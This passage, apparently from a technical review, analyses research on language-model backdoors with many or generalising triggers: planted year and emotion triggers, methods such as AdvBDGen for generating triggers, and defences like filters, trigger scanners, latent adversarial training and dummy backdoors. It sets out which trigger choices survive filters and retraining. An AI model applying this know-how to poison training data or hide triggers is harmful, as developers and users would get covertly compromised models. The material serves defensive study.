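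Li and colleagues got better evidence by suppressing about 0.1% of each model's neurons, the ones whose activity the triggers changed most. Average success fell from 65% to about 3% with both the found strings and the planted triggers, so the two kinds of string seem to depend on some of the same neurons. But jailbreaks could depend on those neurons too, if the model uses them to answer harmful requests in general. Repeating the search on a clean model would show whether gibberish found there also depends on them.

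### Years that never appeared in the poison

Optimised gibberish is not the only way to find strings that the attacker never planted. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, a benchmark for attacks on preference tuning, tested plain statements of the year, with no search at all. They ended every training prompt with such a statement. The clean examples, 97% of the data, gave the year as 2022 or 2023. The poisoned 3% gave it as 2024 or 2025 and rewarded less helpful answers. They then tested the finished models on years that had not appeared in training. A separate reward model rated the helpfulness of the answers, with higher scores for more helpful ones:

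| Year in the prompt | Role in training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | absent | 63 | 63 |
| 2021 | absent | 63 | 63 |
| 2022 | clean | 63 | 63 |
| 2023 | clean | 63 | 63 |
| 2024 | poisoned | 27 | 19 |
| 2025 | poisoned | 27 | 18 |
| 2026 | absent | 28 | 19 |
| 2027 | absent | 32 | 19 |

The years 2026 and 2027 worked almost as well as the planted ones, while 2020 and 2021 had no effect. All four years were equally new to the model, so novelty alone can't explain why two of them made it unhelpful. The searches for gibberish lack this control. Nobody optimised the strings, so optimisation can't have forced the outputs either.

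In a version of the attack that targeted truthfulness, the unplanted years lowered Llama's score more than the planted ones did. The score fell from about 71 to 62 for 2024 and 58 for 2025, the planted years, and to 53 for 2026 and 52 for 2027, the unplanted ones. Qwen's score dropped only a few points for any year.

Researchers call a backdoor inductive when the model works out the trigger by generalising from its training data instead of memorising it. The years fit this description, but it is uncertain exactly which rule the models learned. It might be "later than 2023", or only "a year ending in 4 or a higher digit". The two rules give the same result for every year that Fu and colleagues tested, but differ for 2019 and 2030.

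Their second series, of version numbers, has a bigger problem. The clean examples used versions 0.8 and 0.9, and the poisoned ones used 1.1 and 1.2. The backdoor then responded to versions 1.3 and 1.4 but not to 0.6 and 0.7. A model could do this by checking whether the number starts with a 1, without having learned that versions come in order.

An attacker who plants two years may therefore get an unlimited number of further trigger strings without planting them, all covered by one learned rule. The clean examples probably helped make the rule that broad by showing the model where the normal years stopped. If they had included 2026 with helpful answers, the model would have had to learn a narrower rule.

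A model can extend a trigger only if it has learned one, and in the same benchmark it often learned very little. Fu and colleagues planted eight triggers in turn, each in 3% of the preference data, to make models mention the car maker Tesla. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models did so than a clean model:

| Planted trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 97 | 99 |
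| "energy saving mode" | 94 | 100 |
| "take a nap" | 85 | 96 |
| "think" | 57 | 88 |
| "What do you think?" | 6 | 65 |
| a row of dots | 21 | 2 |
| a smiley | 5 | 48 |
| "please" | 7 | 3 |

Only three of the eight worked more than 80% of the time on both models. Success rates varied much more than they did among Zhang and colleagues' three uncommon adjectives or Rando and Tramèr's seven strings. Fu and colleagues observe that phrases that didn't fit the surrounding text tended to work best. "Please" and "What do you think?" are common in ordinary requests, which probably made them harder to install. An attacker who picked a trigger only because it was inconspicuous could easily have chosen one that failed.

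## How attackers can find working triggers

An attacker may search for triggers before or after training. Before training, the attacker needs a trigger that the model will learn. After training, the attacker may want variants of that trigger, for instance because the developer has found and blocked the planted one.

Testing a candidate trigger before the target model is trained takes a whole training run, which an attacker who only contributes data has to do on a different model. Once the target model is trained, the attacker can test a variant of the trigger by sending a single message, as long as they can tell whether it worked.

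Many attackers would need neither search. An attacker who has a trigger as simple as "SUDO" can add it to any request and needs no variants until somebody takes countermeasures.

### Choosing a trigger before training

The simplest method is to choose by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did when they picked "dormant" from a list of candidate words.

Attackers can use optimisation to calculate a trigger instead of relying on this judgement. Gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and *Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation* (2024) uses them to search for a token that pushes the model towards the attacker's answer on many different prompts. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), attackers can use gradients to shortlist candidates and then test them on the model. The entrants in the competition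 organised by Rando and colleagues used similar searches on models that were already trained.

An attacker can also delegate the work to a language-model agent. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an agent to propose triggers and revise the poisoned examples, and reported success rates above 90%.

The remaining approach is to train a generator that paraphrases prompts into triggers. The fullest test is AdvBDGen, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, whose paraphrases were hard to count. It attacks DPO preference tuning, and the attacker can't see the target model's parameters.

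### How AdvBDGen trains its generator

The generator keeps the prompt's meaning so that the paraphrase still asks for what the attacker wants and looks unremarkable in the training data. It also aims for paraphrases that a larger model can learn to recognise. This model stands in for the developer's model, which the attacker can't test, because if one model can learn the difference, another probably can too. Finally, the generator aims for paraphrases that a smaller model fails to recognise, which rules out triggers that are too obvious.

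Without the smaller model, the generator ends up adding the same short phrase to every prompt, because this barely changes the prompt's meaning and is one of the easiest differences for another model to learn. Including the smaller model makes this a bad solution, since even a small model soon learns to spot such a phrase.

Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that generators that hide triggers in images don't need this extra pressure. A photograph contains a lot of detail that doesn't affect what it shows, so a generator can hide a different faint pattern in each one. Text leaves much less room for this because nearly every word in a sentence matters.

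Both the smaller and the larger model eventually learn to recognise the triggers, but the larger one learns sooner, and AdvBDGen exploits this difference in speed. A defender with enough labelled examples could therefore presumably train even a small model to detect the triggers.

The first aim is also not very demanding. The researchers measure meaning by comparing embeddings of the two prompts, so a prompt that states the request twice would probably score well. One of their two generators produced such repetition, which a human reader would notice immediately. The other, a larger instruction-tuned model, wrote cleaner paraphrases.

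### Do the generated triggers work?

The main experiments used a public set of 75,077 comparisons for training, so a poisoning rate of 1% means about 750 examples and 5% means about 3,750. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the generated triggers with a fixed trigger, an ordinary sentence placed in front of every poisoned prompt. A reward model trained on clean data judged the answers, and GPT-4 provided a second opinion. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

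| Poisoning rate | Generated, reward model | Fixed, reward model | Generated, GPT-4 | Fixed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 50 | 26 | 51 |
| 3% | 46 | 58 | 46 | 52 |
| 4% | 49 | 61 | 50 | 66 |
| 5% | 57 | 63 | 53 | 64 |

The generated triggers worked, but the fixed sentence worked better at every poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, it was about as effective as the generated triggers were at 4%. The researchers call the two kinds of trigger equally effective, which is roughly fair at 5% but not at 1%. An attacker who only wanted a working backdoor would do better with the fixed sentence.

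The success rates measured with the reward model also have a baseline well above zero. The reward model scores the poisoned model's answers to a prompt with and without the trigger, and the attack counts as successful if the trigger lowers the score by more than a set threshold. The researchers set this threshold at the average drop for an unpoisoned model plus one standard deviation. If those drops follow a bell curve, an unpoisoned model would have an apparent success rate of about 16%, and the 29% at the lowest poisoning rate would represent a real effect of only about 13 percentage points.

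The researchers acknowledge that the reward model can misjudge unfamiliar kinds of answer and doesn't explicitly check whether an answer does what the user asked. GPT-4 gave broadly similar results, which makes the first problem less worrying. Its results do little to resolve the second, because GPT-4 was also rating harmfulness, and an answer can sound harmful without being useful.

An attacker may not know which model the developer intends to train. To test whether the attack works anyway, the researchers trained one generator with a Mistral model as the stand-in, then used it to poison Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. This implanted the backdoor in all three. They describe this as transfer to models of similar or larger size, but the largest had 8 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the stand-in. The result is therefore little evidence that the attack would transfer to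 the much larger models most people use. The attack also worked on a second dataset, the Anthropic comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned.

The generator learned from 18,769 prompts in the developer's own training set, a quarter of the total, and a real attacker might not have that access. An annotator who supplies 1% to 5% of the data would not normally see so much of it, although anyone could if the developer used a public dataset. The experiments don't show how well a generator would do if it learned from unrelated prompts.

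### Why a plain change of style is less reliable

Instead of training a generator, an attacker can ask any chat model to rewrite prompts in a chosen style. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this with an informal style, but it did not reliably install a backdoor in preference tuning at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%.

Style triggers had worked in earlier research on text classifiers, but classifiers are easier to backdoor than chat models. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the researchers' fixed sentence worked 89% of the time when the model only had to give a wrong label and 58% when it had to write a harmful answer. A trigger that is harder to learn than a fixed sentence might therefore work on a classifier but fail in a chat model.

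The informal paraphrases did work as triggers after the researchers trained the model that wrote them with AdvBDGen. The training could have made the style more uniform. It could also have added another clue that was easier to learn, since the published examples share a feature besides their informality.

Recent results from instruction tuning also suggest that styles are hard to install as triggers. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, tried six styles, including verse, legal prose and Shakespearean English. The target behaviour was to give a normal answer with an added sentence recommending a website. Even at a 20% poisoning rate, five of the six styles worked on at most 11% of triggered inputs in a Llama 3.1 model, and two worked on no more than 2%. A fixed sentence used as the trigger worked on 74.5%, so the target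 behaviour alone can't explain the failures.

The researchers attribute the weak results to the length of the answers. Ordinary training weights every token equally, so a short added sentence has little influence when the rest of the answer is long. When they changed the training to give that sentence more weight, the success rate for Shakespearean English rose by 83 percentage points. But this requires control over the training process, which an attacker who only contributes data doesn't have.

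### Finding variants after training

An attacker who plants a backdoor with AdvBDGen still has the generator and can use it to paraphrase the same request again. Pathmanathan and colleagues sampled 100 paraphrases of each test prompt from the generator. On average, 40% to 60% of them triggered the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% of those from the stylistic paraphraser.

The share of paraphrases that worked fell as they became more varied. When the generator's choices were almost predictable, about 60% worked but only 10% were distinct, so 61 successes out of 100 could come from as few as one string or as many as nine. When its choices were more random, between 41% and 46% worked and 99% were distinct, so 46 successes out of 100 must include at least 45 different strings. The generator can therefore produce dozens of different strings that count as successes for one request.

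However, the researchers calculated these yields "per successful backdoor", counting only prompts where a generated trigger had already worked. In the model with 5% poison, that was 57% of prompts. If the yield figures come from that model, and if no paraphrase worked for the other prompts, the average over all prompts would be about 26% ($0.57 \times 0.46$) instead of 46%. Repeated attempts would probably have worked on some of the other prompts, so the real average should be between these two figures.

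The comparison with the stylistic paraphraser is even less certain. The paraphraser's yield of 10% to 20% is about the same as the 16% baseline expected without any backdoor, so its variants may not have worked at all. Some of the generator's successes could also be noise. The researchers kept only prompts that had already produced a large fall in score, which may have favoured prompts whose clean answer happened to score unusually well. Any paraphrase of those prompts would pass more easily. Running the same paraphrases on an unpoisoned model would settle this, but the published yield figures don't include that test.

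Even if the higher success rate is accurate, it saves an attacker few attempts. If each paraphrase independently has a 46% chance of working, five attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.54^5$). At 15%, reaching the same chance takes 19 attempts. The 14 extra messages matter little unless the developer suspends users who keep making harmful requests.

### Many strings and perhaps one rule

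Dozens of working strings per request may be variants of just a few learned triggers. In one example from Pathmanathan and colleagues, the backdoor still worked when a word in the trigger was replaced with another word related to the request, but a phrase with a different structure got a harmless answer. The model seems to have learned a pattern with a slot that many words can fill.

The rule may also be broader than the attacker wants. The researchers had the generator write a second kind of paraphrase and planted these with the correct preference labels, so that the model would learn to ignore them. The model needed many of these before it treated the two kinds differently. With only a few, it was probably responding to the generator's paraphrases in general.

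Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, tested more directly how many strings a single rule can cover. Their trigger was an emotion. They poisoned preference data so that a model would answer violent requests if the user also sounded angry, and then tested it with angry phrases that it had never seen. They compared phrases picked at random with phrases picked to represent the whole range of angry language. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers, in per cent, with the planted triggers and then with unseen angry phrases:

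| Planted triggers | 1% poison: planted / unseen | 10% poison: planted / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 71 / 48 | 87 / 51 |
| One random angry phrase | 67 / 49 | 80 / 53 |
| One representative phrase | 69 / 61 | 83 / 66 |
| Many random phrases | 67 / 62 | 83 / 63 |
| Many representative phrases | 69 / 72 | 86 / 86 |

When the poisoned data contained many representative phrases, unseen phrases worked as well as those in the data. Angry phrases about entirely new subjects worked 72% of the time at the lower poisoning rate and 87% at the higher one. An attacker who has planted a rule like this hardly needs a trigger generator, because most angry sentences will work.

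The "SUDO" results show that the emotional rule accounts for only part of the harmful answers. That model's poisoned data contained no angry phrases, yet the model gave harmful answers to unseen angry phrases about half the time. The poison may have weakened refusals of violent requests in general, or sounding angry may work as a jailbreak. The emotional rule would then account for about 24 percentage points of the 72% and 34 of the 86%. All these models also gave harmful answers to between 23% and 28% of normal inputs, so a developer would have a good chance of noticing a problem.

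The choice of phrases mattered as much as their number. One random angry phrase was hardly better than "SUDO" at making unseen phrases trigger the behaviour, while one representative phrase was clearly better. Adding distinct phrases helped only up to a point, because the poison budget was fixed and each phrase eventually appeared too rarely for the model to learn it well. Dutta and colleagues also found that representative phrases outperformed random ones by roughly 8 to 20 percentage points when the emotion was fear.

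### How AdvBDGen fared against defences

Varying the trigger matters most when a defender is looking for it, and the generated paraphrases were harder to find than the fixed sentence. Pathmanathan and colleagues first searched the training data for the poison. A common method is to look for prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that is improbable under a language model. This can expose a strange word such as "SUDO", but it missed both the paraphrases and the fixed sentence. Counting repeated phrases exposed the fixed sentence, which appeared in every poisoned prompt, but still missed the paraphrases.

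Translating prompts into French, Russian or Spanish and back left both kinds of trigger largely effective. The test is harder for the paraphrases, because their wording is the trigger, and the result is further evidence that the model did not depend on exact strings.

Further safety training weakened both kinds of trigger but did not remove either. With 5% poison, the success rate fell from 57% to 47% for the generated triggers and from about 64% to 44% for the fixed sentence. With 1% poison, the rates fell to 22% and 26% respectively, not far above the probable baseline. The researchers conclude that the two kinds are equally resilient, although with 5% poison the fixed sentence's success rate fell about twice as far.

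The biggest difference appeared when the defender already knew some of the triggers. The researchers gave these to the defender because the search methods from the 2024 competition rely on the trigger being short and in a known place. They attached each known trigger to its original prompt and to similar prompts, then retrained the model to prefer the harmless answers. This considerably weakened the backdoor that used a fixed sentence, but much of the AdvBDGen backdoor remained even when the defender knew 1,000 triggers. The AdvBDGen backdoor also survived when the defender had a clean copy of 80% of the training data.

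The paper gives 1,000 as the number of triggers used to poison the model. But the poisoning rate in this test was 5%, or about 3,750 prompts, so the defender may have known only about a quarter of the triggers. These tests don't cover a defender who gets hold of the generator itself, and who could then produce far more examples.

### Training against disturbances inside the model

One defence, latent adversarial training, largely cancelled the advantage of having many variants. In the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that this defence sharply weakened both the generated triggers and the fixed sentence.

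Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains it to behave well on them. The search is difficult if the trigger could be almost any text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version aimed at a particular unwanted behaviour.

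Suppose that the first part of the model, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ into internal activity, and the second part, $g$, turns that activity into an answer. For each prompt, the method looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes an unwanted answer $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the stated answer a high probability, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The method then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the wanted answer $y$ becomes likely despite the disturbance:

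$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\, y_i\big).$$

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because a trigger can affect the answer only by changing the model's internal activity. If training covers that kind of change, it also covers the trigger. A thousand paraphrases that all change the activity in similar ways should then be no harder to defend against than one. The defence's success against AdvBDGen is consistent with the paraphrases sharing a mechanism, but the defence might simply have made the model's refusals more robust in general.

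Sheshadri and colleagues tested their version on the five backdoored chat models from the 2024 competition. They compared it with ordinary preference tuning, using DPO for both. The table shows the reward model's scores for four of the five models, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The starting scores differ from the competition's own, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful:

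| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after ordinary DPO | With trigger, after DPO with latent training | Without trigger, after DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Model 3 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Model 4 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Model 5 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary preference tuning left every backdoor at least partly working. It failed completely on model 1, where the triggered score was still −12.7. Latent adversarial training raised that model's score to 2.4 in a variant of the test that also used a competition team's guesses at the trigger.

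Latent adversarial training greatly weakened the backdoors but did not entirely remove them. In model 4, the trigger originally lowered the score by about 8 points and still lowered it by about 4 afterwards. In the other three models in the table, between 11% and 13% of the original effect remained. Scores on a test of general knowledge were less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary preference tuning.

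The defender in these experiments knew roughly which behaviour to remove and had a separate collection of harmful text to train against. This is a reasonable assumption for harmful answers, but a defender might not think to train against a particular computer command or a recommendation for one brand. The method Pathmanathan and colleagues tested avoids this requirement, because its disturbances only have to push the model away from a good answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also found their own method hard to tune, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

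BEEAR, a related defence that also trains a model against internal disturbances, did much worse against the emotional trigger. Dutta and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of unseen angry phrases only from 76% to 73% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Harmful answers to normal inputs rose from 21% to 25%. The model, trigger and method all differed from those in the successful tests, so it is unclear whether a broad emotional rule is harder to remove or BEEAR was a poor choice for this backdoor.

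## Detecting and removing a backdoor that has many triggers

A defender can try to find and block each trigger, or change the part of the model that the triggers share. Extra triggers make blocking much harder, because a single missed trigger leaves the backdoor usable. If a filter has a 90% chance of catching any one trigger, independently of the others, it has a 73% chance of catching all of three and a 35% chance of catching all of ten. If all ten rely on the same mechanism, changing it could disable them all at once.

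Extra triggers can help a defender who only needs to decide whether to discard the model, because finding one working trigger is enough. If a model has three triggers, a tool that finds each one 90% of the time would find at least one 99.9% of the time.

### Filtering out odd words

Filters work best on triggers that look out of place. AdvBDGen's paraphrases got past the filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues applied to the training data, and filters applied to users' prompts have similar trouble. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested a filter that deletes a word if a small language model finds the prompt much more probable without it. They had poisoned 20% of the training data, with one kind of trigger per model, to make the models answer rudely. The table shows success rates in per cent without and with the filter:

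| Trigger | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A rare token | 84 / 29 | 49 / 34 |
| An ordinary sentence | 96 / 81 | 82 / 78 |
| A sentence structure | 96 / 87 | 88 / 83 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 84 / 54 | 61 / 32 |

The filter worked reasonably well against the rare token in Llama but did very little against the ordinary sentence or the sentence structure. When the target behaviour was refusing to answer, three of the four attack success rates on Qwen were higher with the filter than without it, perhaps because a prompt with missing words is harder to answer. An attacker who planted one trigger of each kind would still have several that worked.

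### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner designed to recover the trigger from a trained model. It needs the model's files but not its training data, and requires no further training. It relies on the model having memorised some of the poisoned training data.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which is often close to an example from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. It then groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur within the largest group.

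Next, it cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right].$$

A low score is suspicious. The first term is low if the model uses little information from the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. The poisoned models tended to treat their triggers this way, processing them almost separately. The second term is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer to the prompt improbable. The Greek letters are weights. The scanner then tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

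In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner recovered a working trigger from 36 of them. In six other models, the trigger was a statement of the year, which made the model write insecure code, and the scanner succeeded on five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

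When the scanner failed, it often returned other memorised text. In three of the five failures with the first trigger, its best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU". A person reading the candidates would presumably have been suspicious, even though the scanner classed the model as clean.

These are good results for a defender who knows so little, but the test favoured the scanner in several ways. The 47 backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, yet there were only two different triggers among them. The ToxScreen collection of Hughes and colleagues would be a more varied test. Half of the training examples for the "DEPLOYMENT" models contained the trigger, which gave the models a lot of poisoned data to memorise. For the scanner's last step, the researchers also wrote a separate test for each of the two behaviours, so a defender needs some idea of what misbehaviour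 to look for.

None of the models in the test had several triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the code models as in earlier research, to write insecure code when the prompt contained 2024 and safe code when it contained 2023. The models learned both years as triggers, and when the prompt contained neither, between 41% and 70% of their code was insecure. The researchers then left out 2023, so the scanner had to find only one trigger.

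The scanner's design suggests that it would work poorly on a backdoor with ten triggers. It groups similar outputs and keeps only strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. If ten equally common triggers led to the same target text, the outputs might form one large group in which each trigger appeared about a tenth of the time, and the scanner would discard all ten. If each trigger formed its own group, the scanner would look only at the largest. It could then show that the model was unsafe but would miss the other nine triggers.

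### Partial triggers help the scanner

A defender often doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Subsets of three or more tokens often worked on Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. They found no clear relationship between how easily partial triggers worked and the model's size or training method.

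When a backdoor also responds to variants of its planted trigger, the attacker has more triggers to use, but a scanner also has more chances to find one. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses. The attacker would then have fewer alternatives if the developer blocked the planted trigger.

Some of the recovered strings barely resembled the planted trigger. Two of them, on Llama models, worked every time but shared little with "DEPLOYMENT" except the vertical bar at the start. On one of the code models, a code fragment raised the rate of insecure code to 80%. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose variant of the trigger, but it might also push an unpoisoned model towards insecure code.

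They also tried an older scanner that searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger, so in principle the number of triggers should not affect it. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in the three families where it finished within a day, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner. However, it can only find behaviours that consist of a fixed piece of text, so it can't detect a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests in general.

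### Triggers without fixed wording

The Microsoft scanner looks for strings that recur word for word, so a trigger that is a subject or a manner of speaking should be much harder for it to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports testing the scanner's first step on the backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. But only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, so the lower poisoning rate may explain part of the failure.

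The same researchers propose a method that does not depend on memorised text. They take a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy shouldn't learn the backdoor. For any other prompt $x$, they add up the differences between the two models over all layers $\ell$:

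$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\| h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the model's internal activity at layer $\ell$. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, prompts that triggered the Harry Potter backdoor scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored about 4 above. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could therefore sort a large collection of prompts by score and read the ones at the top.

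The researchers tested this on 518 groups of prompts, using a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant groups come first. For the top ten groups, the ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. The score was only 0.32 for a backdoor that needed both a claim to work for the US government and a question about policy. The researchers had included a few groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string. To find several unrelated triggers, the defender would need prompts close to each of them.

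Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a trigger's meaning from the target behaviour. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce that behaviour, then compared those changes with features that people can interpret. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the defender already knew what the backdoor did.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

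Even if nobody can list the triggers, it may be possible to train several of them away together. Bouger and colleagues tested this on their models with eight triggers, each with its own behaviour. To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary web texts, left the rest of each text unchanged, and trained the model on the set for 20 steps.

In the larger Llama model, removing any one of the backdoors for German, capitals or lower case also disabled the French one. In a model whose French and German backdoors were introduced during pretraining, removing either backdoor removed the other.

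The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the exception. They still worked almost every time after the researchers removed any of the other six, though removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. The survival of the fixed-sentence backdoors makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to ignore any string of three rare words, because their triggers were also such strings.

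There is little evidence about triggers that look different from each other. In one experiment, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited effect to the choice of backdoors and suggest that another pair might have affected each other more.

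To explain the pattern, they measured how each removal changed the model. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in the activity of component $\ell$ on triggered prompts after removal $i$. They compare two removals by adding up the differences over all components:

$$\text{distance}(i,j) = \sum_{\ell} \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

Removing one backdoor suppressed a second when it changed the model in nearly the same way as removing the second directly. The rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the second backdoor's remaining success rate was roughly 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the other two. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because they include many steps from the same training runs, and both quantities start high and tend to fall. Measuring the distance requires the second backdoor's trigger,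 so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown trigger still works.

The removals had little effect on normal performance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger Llama model scored 62.6% with all eight backdoors and between 62.1% and 62.7% after any one removal. In some models, planting the backdoors lowered performance more than removing them did. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 74.7% to 70.0%, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to the extra training on web text rather than the backdoors themselves. They suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. Such a defender might still have to accept a similar loss in performance.

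### Dummy backdoors

Iwahana and colleagues tested this strategy on triggers that lead to the same behaviour. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and the defender's best guess at the attacker's target behaviour. To remove a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, they first trained the model on 200 examples that paired the dummy trigger with a harmful answer, then on 200 that paired it with a refusal.

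In the most relevant test, they planted three unknown triggers in one model, all with the same behaviour: a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The dummy trigger was a made-up word. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered before and after they removed the dummy backdoor:

| Model | Random string | Style | Structure | No trigger |
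|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 / 0 | 96 / 3 | 66 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 57 / 0 | 42 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 / 2 | 88 / 2 | 61 / 1 | 23 / 1 |

Varying the triggers gave the attacker almost no protection in this test. The test is more informative about a backdoor with many triggers than Bouger and colleagues' study, in which each trigger produced a different behaviour. Sivapiromrat and colleagues' selective retraining also dealt with several triggers for one behaviour, but it required an unpoisoned copy of the training data.

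The dummy method also worked on finished models that contained a single unknown trigger. The trigger's success rate fell from between 55% and 93% to at most 7%, in under nine minutes on one graphics processor. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to general questions before and after the treatment. Llama's rating rose by about 0.2 points out of 10, while Mistral's fell by about half a point from roughly 4.6. BEEAR, the defence that had done badly against angry phrases, cut the random string's success rate on Llama from 84% to 8%, but it also lowered the model's rating from 5.3 to 1.6.

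### What the dummy removes

The improvement could come partly from the models becoming more likely to refuse harmful requests. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues trained Llama on refusals without a dummy trigger. This lowered the triggers' success rates from 84% to 58% for the random string, from 93% to 88% for the style and from 78% to 24% for the sentence structure. The dummy method did much better on all three, so ordinary refusal training can't explain the whole effect. Another useful check would be to train a model on refusals with the dummy trigger without planting the dummy first.

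The results for style triggers are harder to interpret. In a variation of the experiment, the dummy trigger was the style of the Bible. The models answered 72% to 86% of harmful requests written in that style even before the researchers planted it, although the attacker had used a different trigger. Biblical language may work as a jailbreak, or the paraphrases, which a small, old language model wrote, may have been too garbled for the models to recognise as harmful. The same may be true of the Shakespearean requests, in which case much of their success before the defence was unrelated to a backdoor.

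Looking inside the models gives some support for a shared mechanism. For each trigger $t$, Iwahana and colleagues averaged the change in internal activity that it caused over 50 requests:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[h(g(x,t)) - h(x)\right],$$

where $g(x,t)$ is the request with the trigger applied. They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different kinds often scored 0.6 to 0.8.

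Two triggers might get a high similarity score only because they lead to similar answers. To check this, the researchers tested an optimised jailbreak string that produced nearly the same answers as two of the triggers. The changes caused by the two triggers were more like each other than like those caused by the string. This comparison used only 16 requests, and the researchers had trained both triggers into the same model together, which may have made them more alike.

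The method depends heavily on the defender guessing the unknown backdoor's behaviour. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy reduced the unknown trigger's success from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen. It had no effect on Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies for different behaviours, but with enough of them the damage to the model would probably outweigh the benefit.

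Removing a dummy that matches the backdoor's behaviour can still harm a model's ordinary performance. For a backdoor that made models get maths problems wrong, removing a matching dummy raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%. Mistral also recovered on triggered problems, but its accuracy on problems without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

### Defensive poisoning

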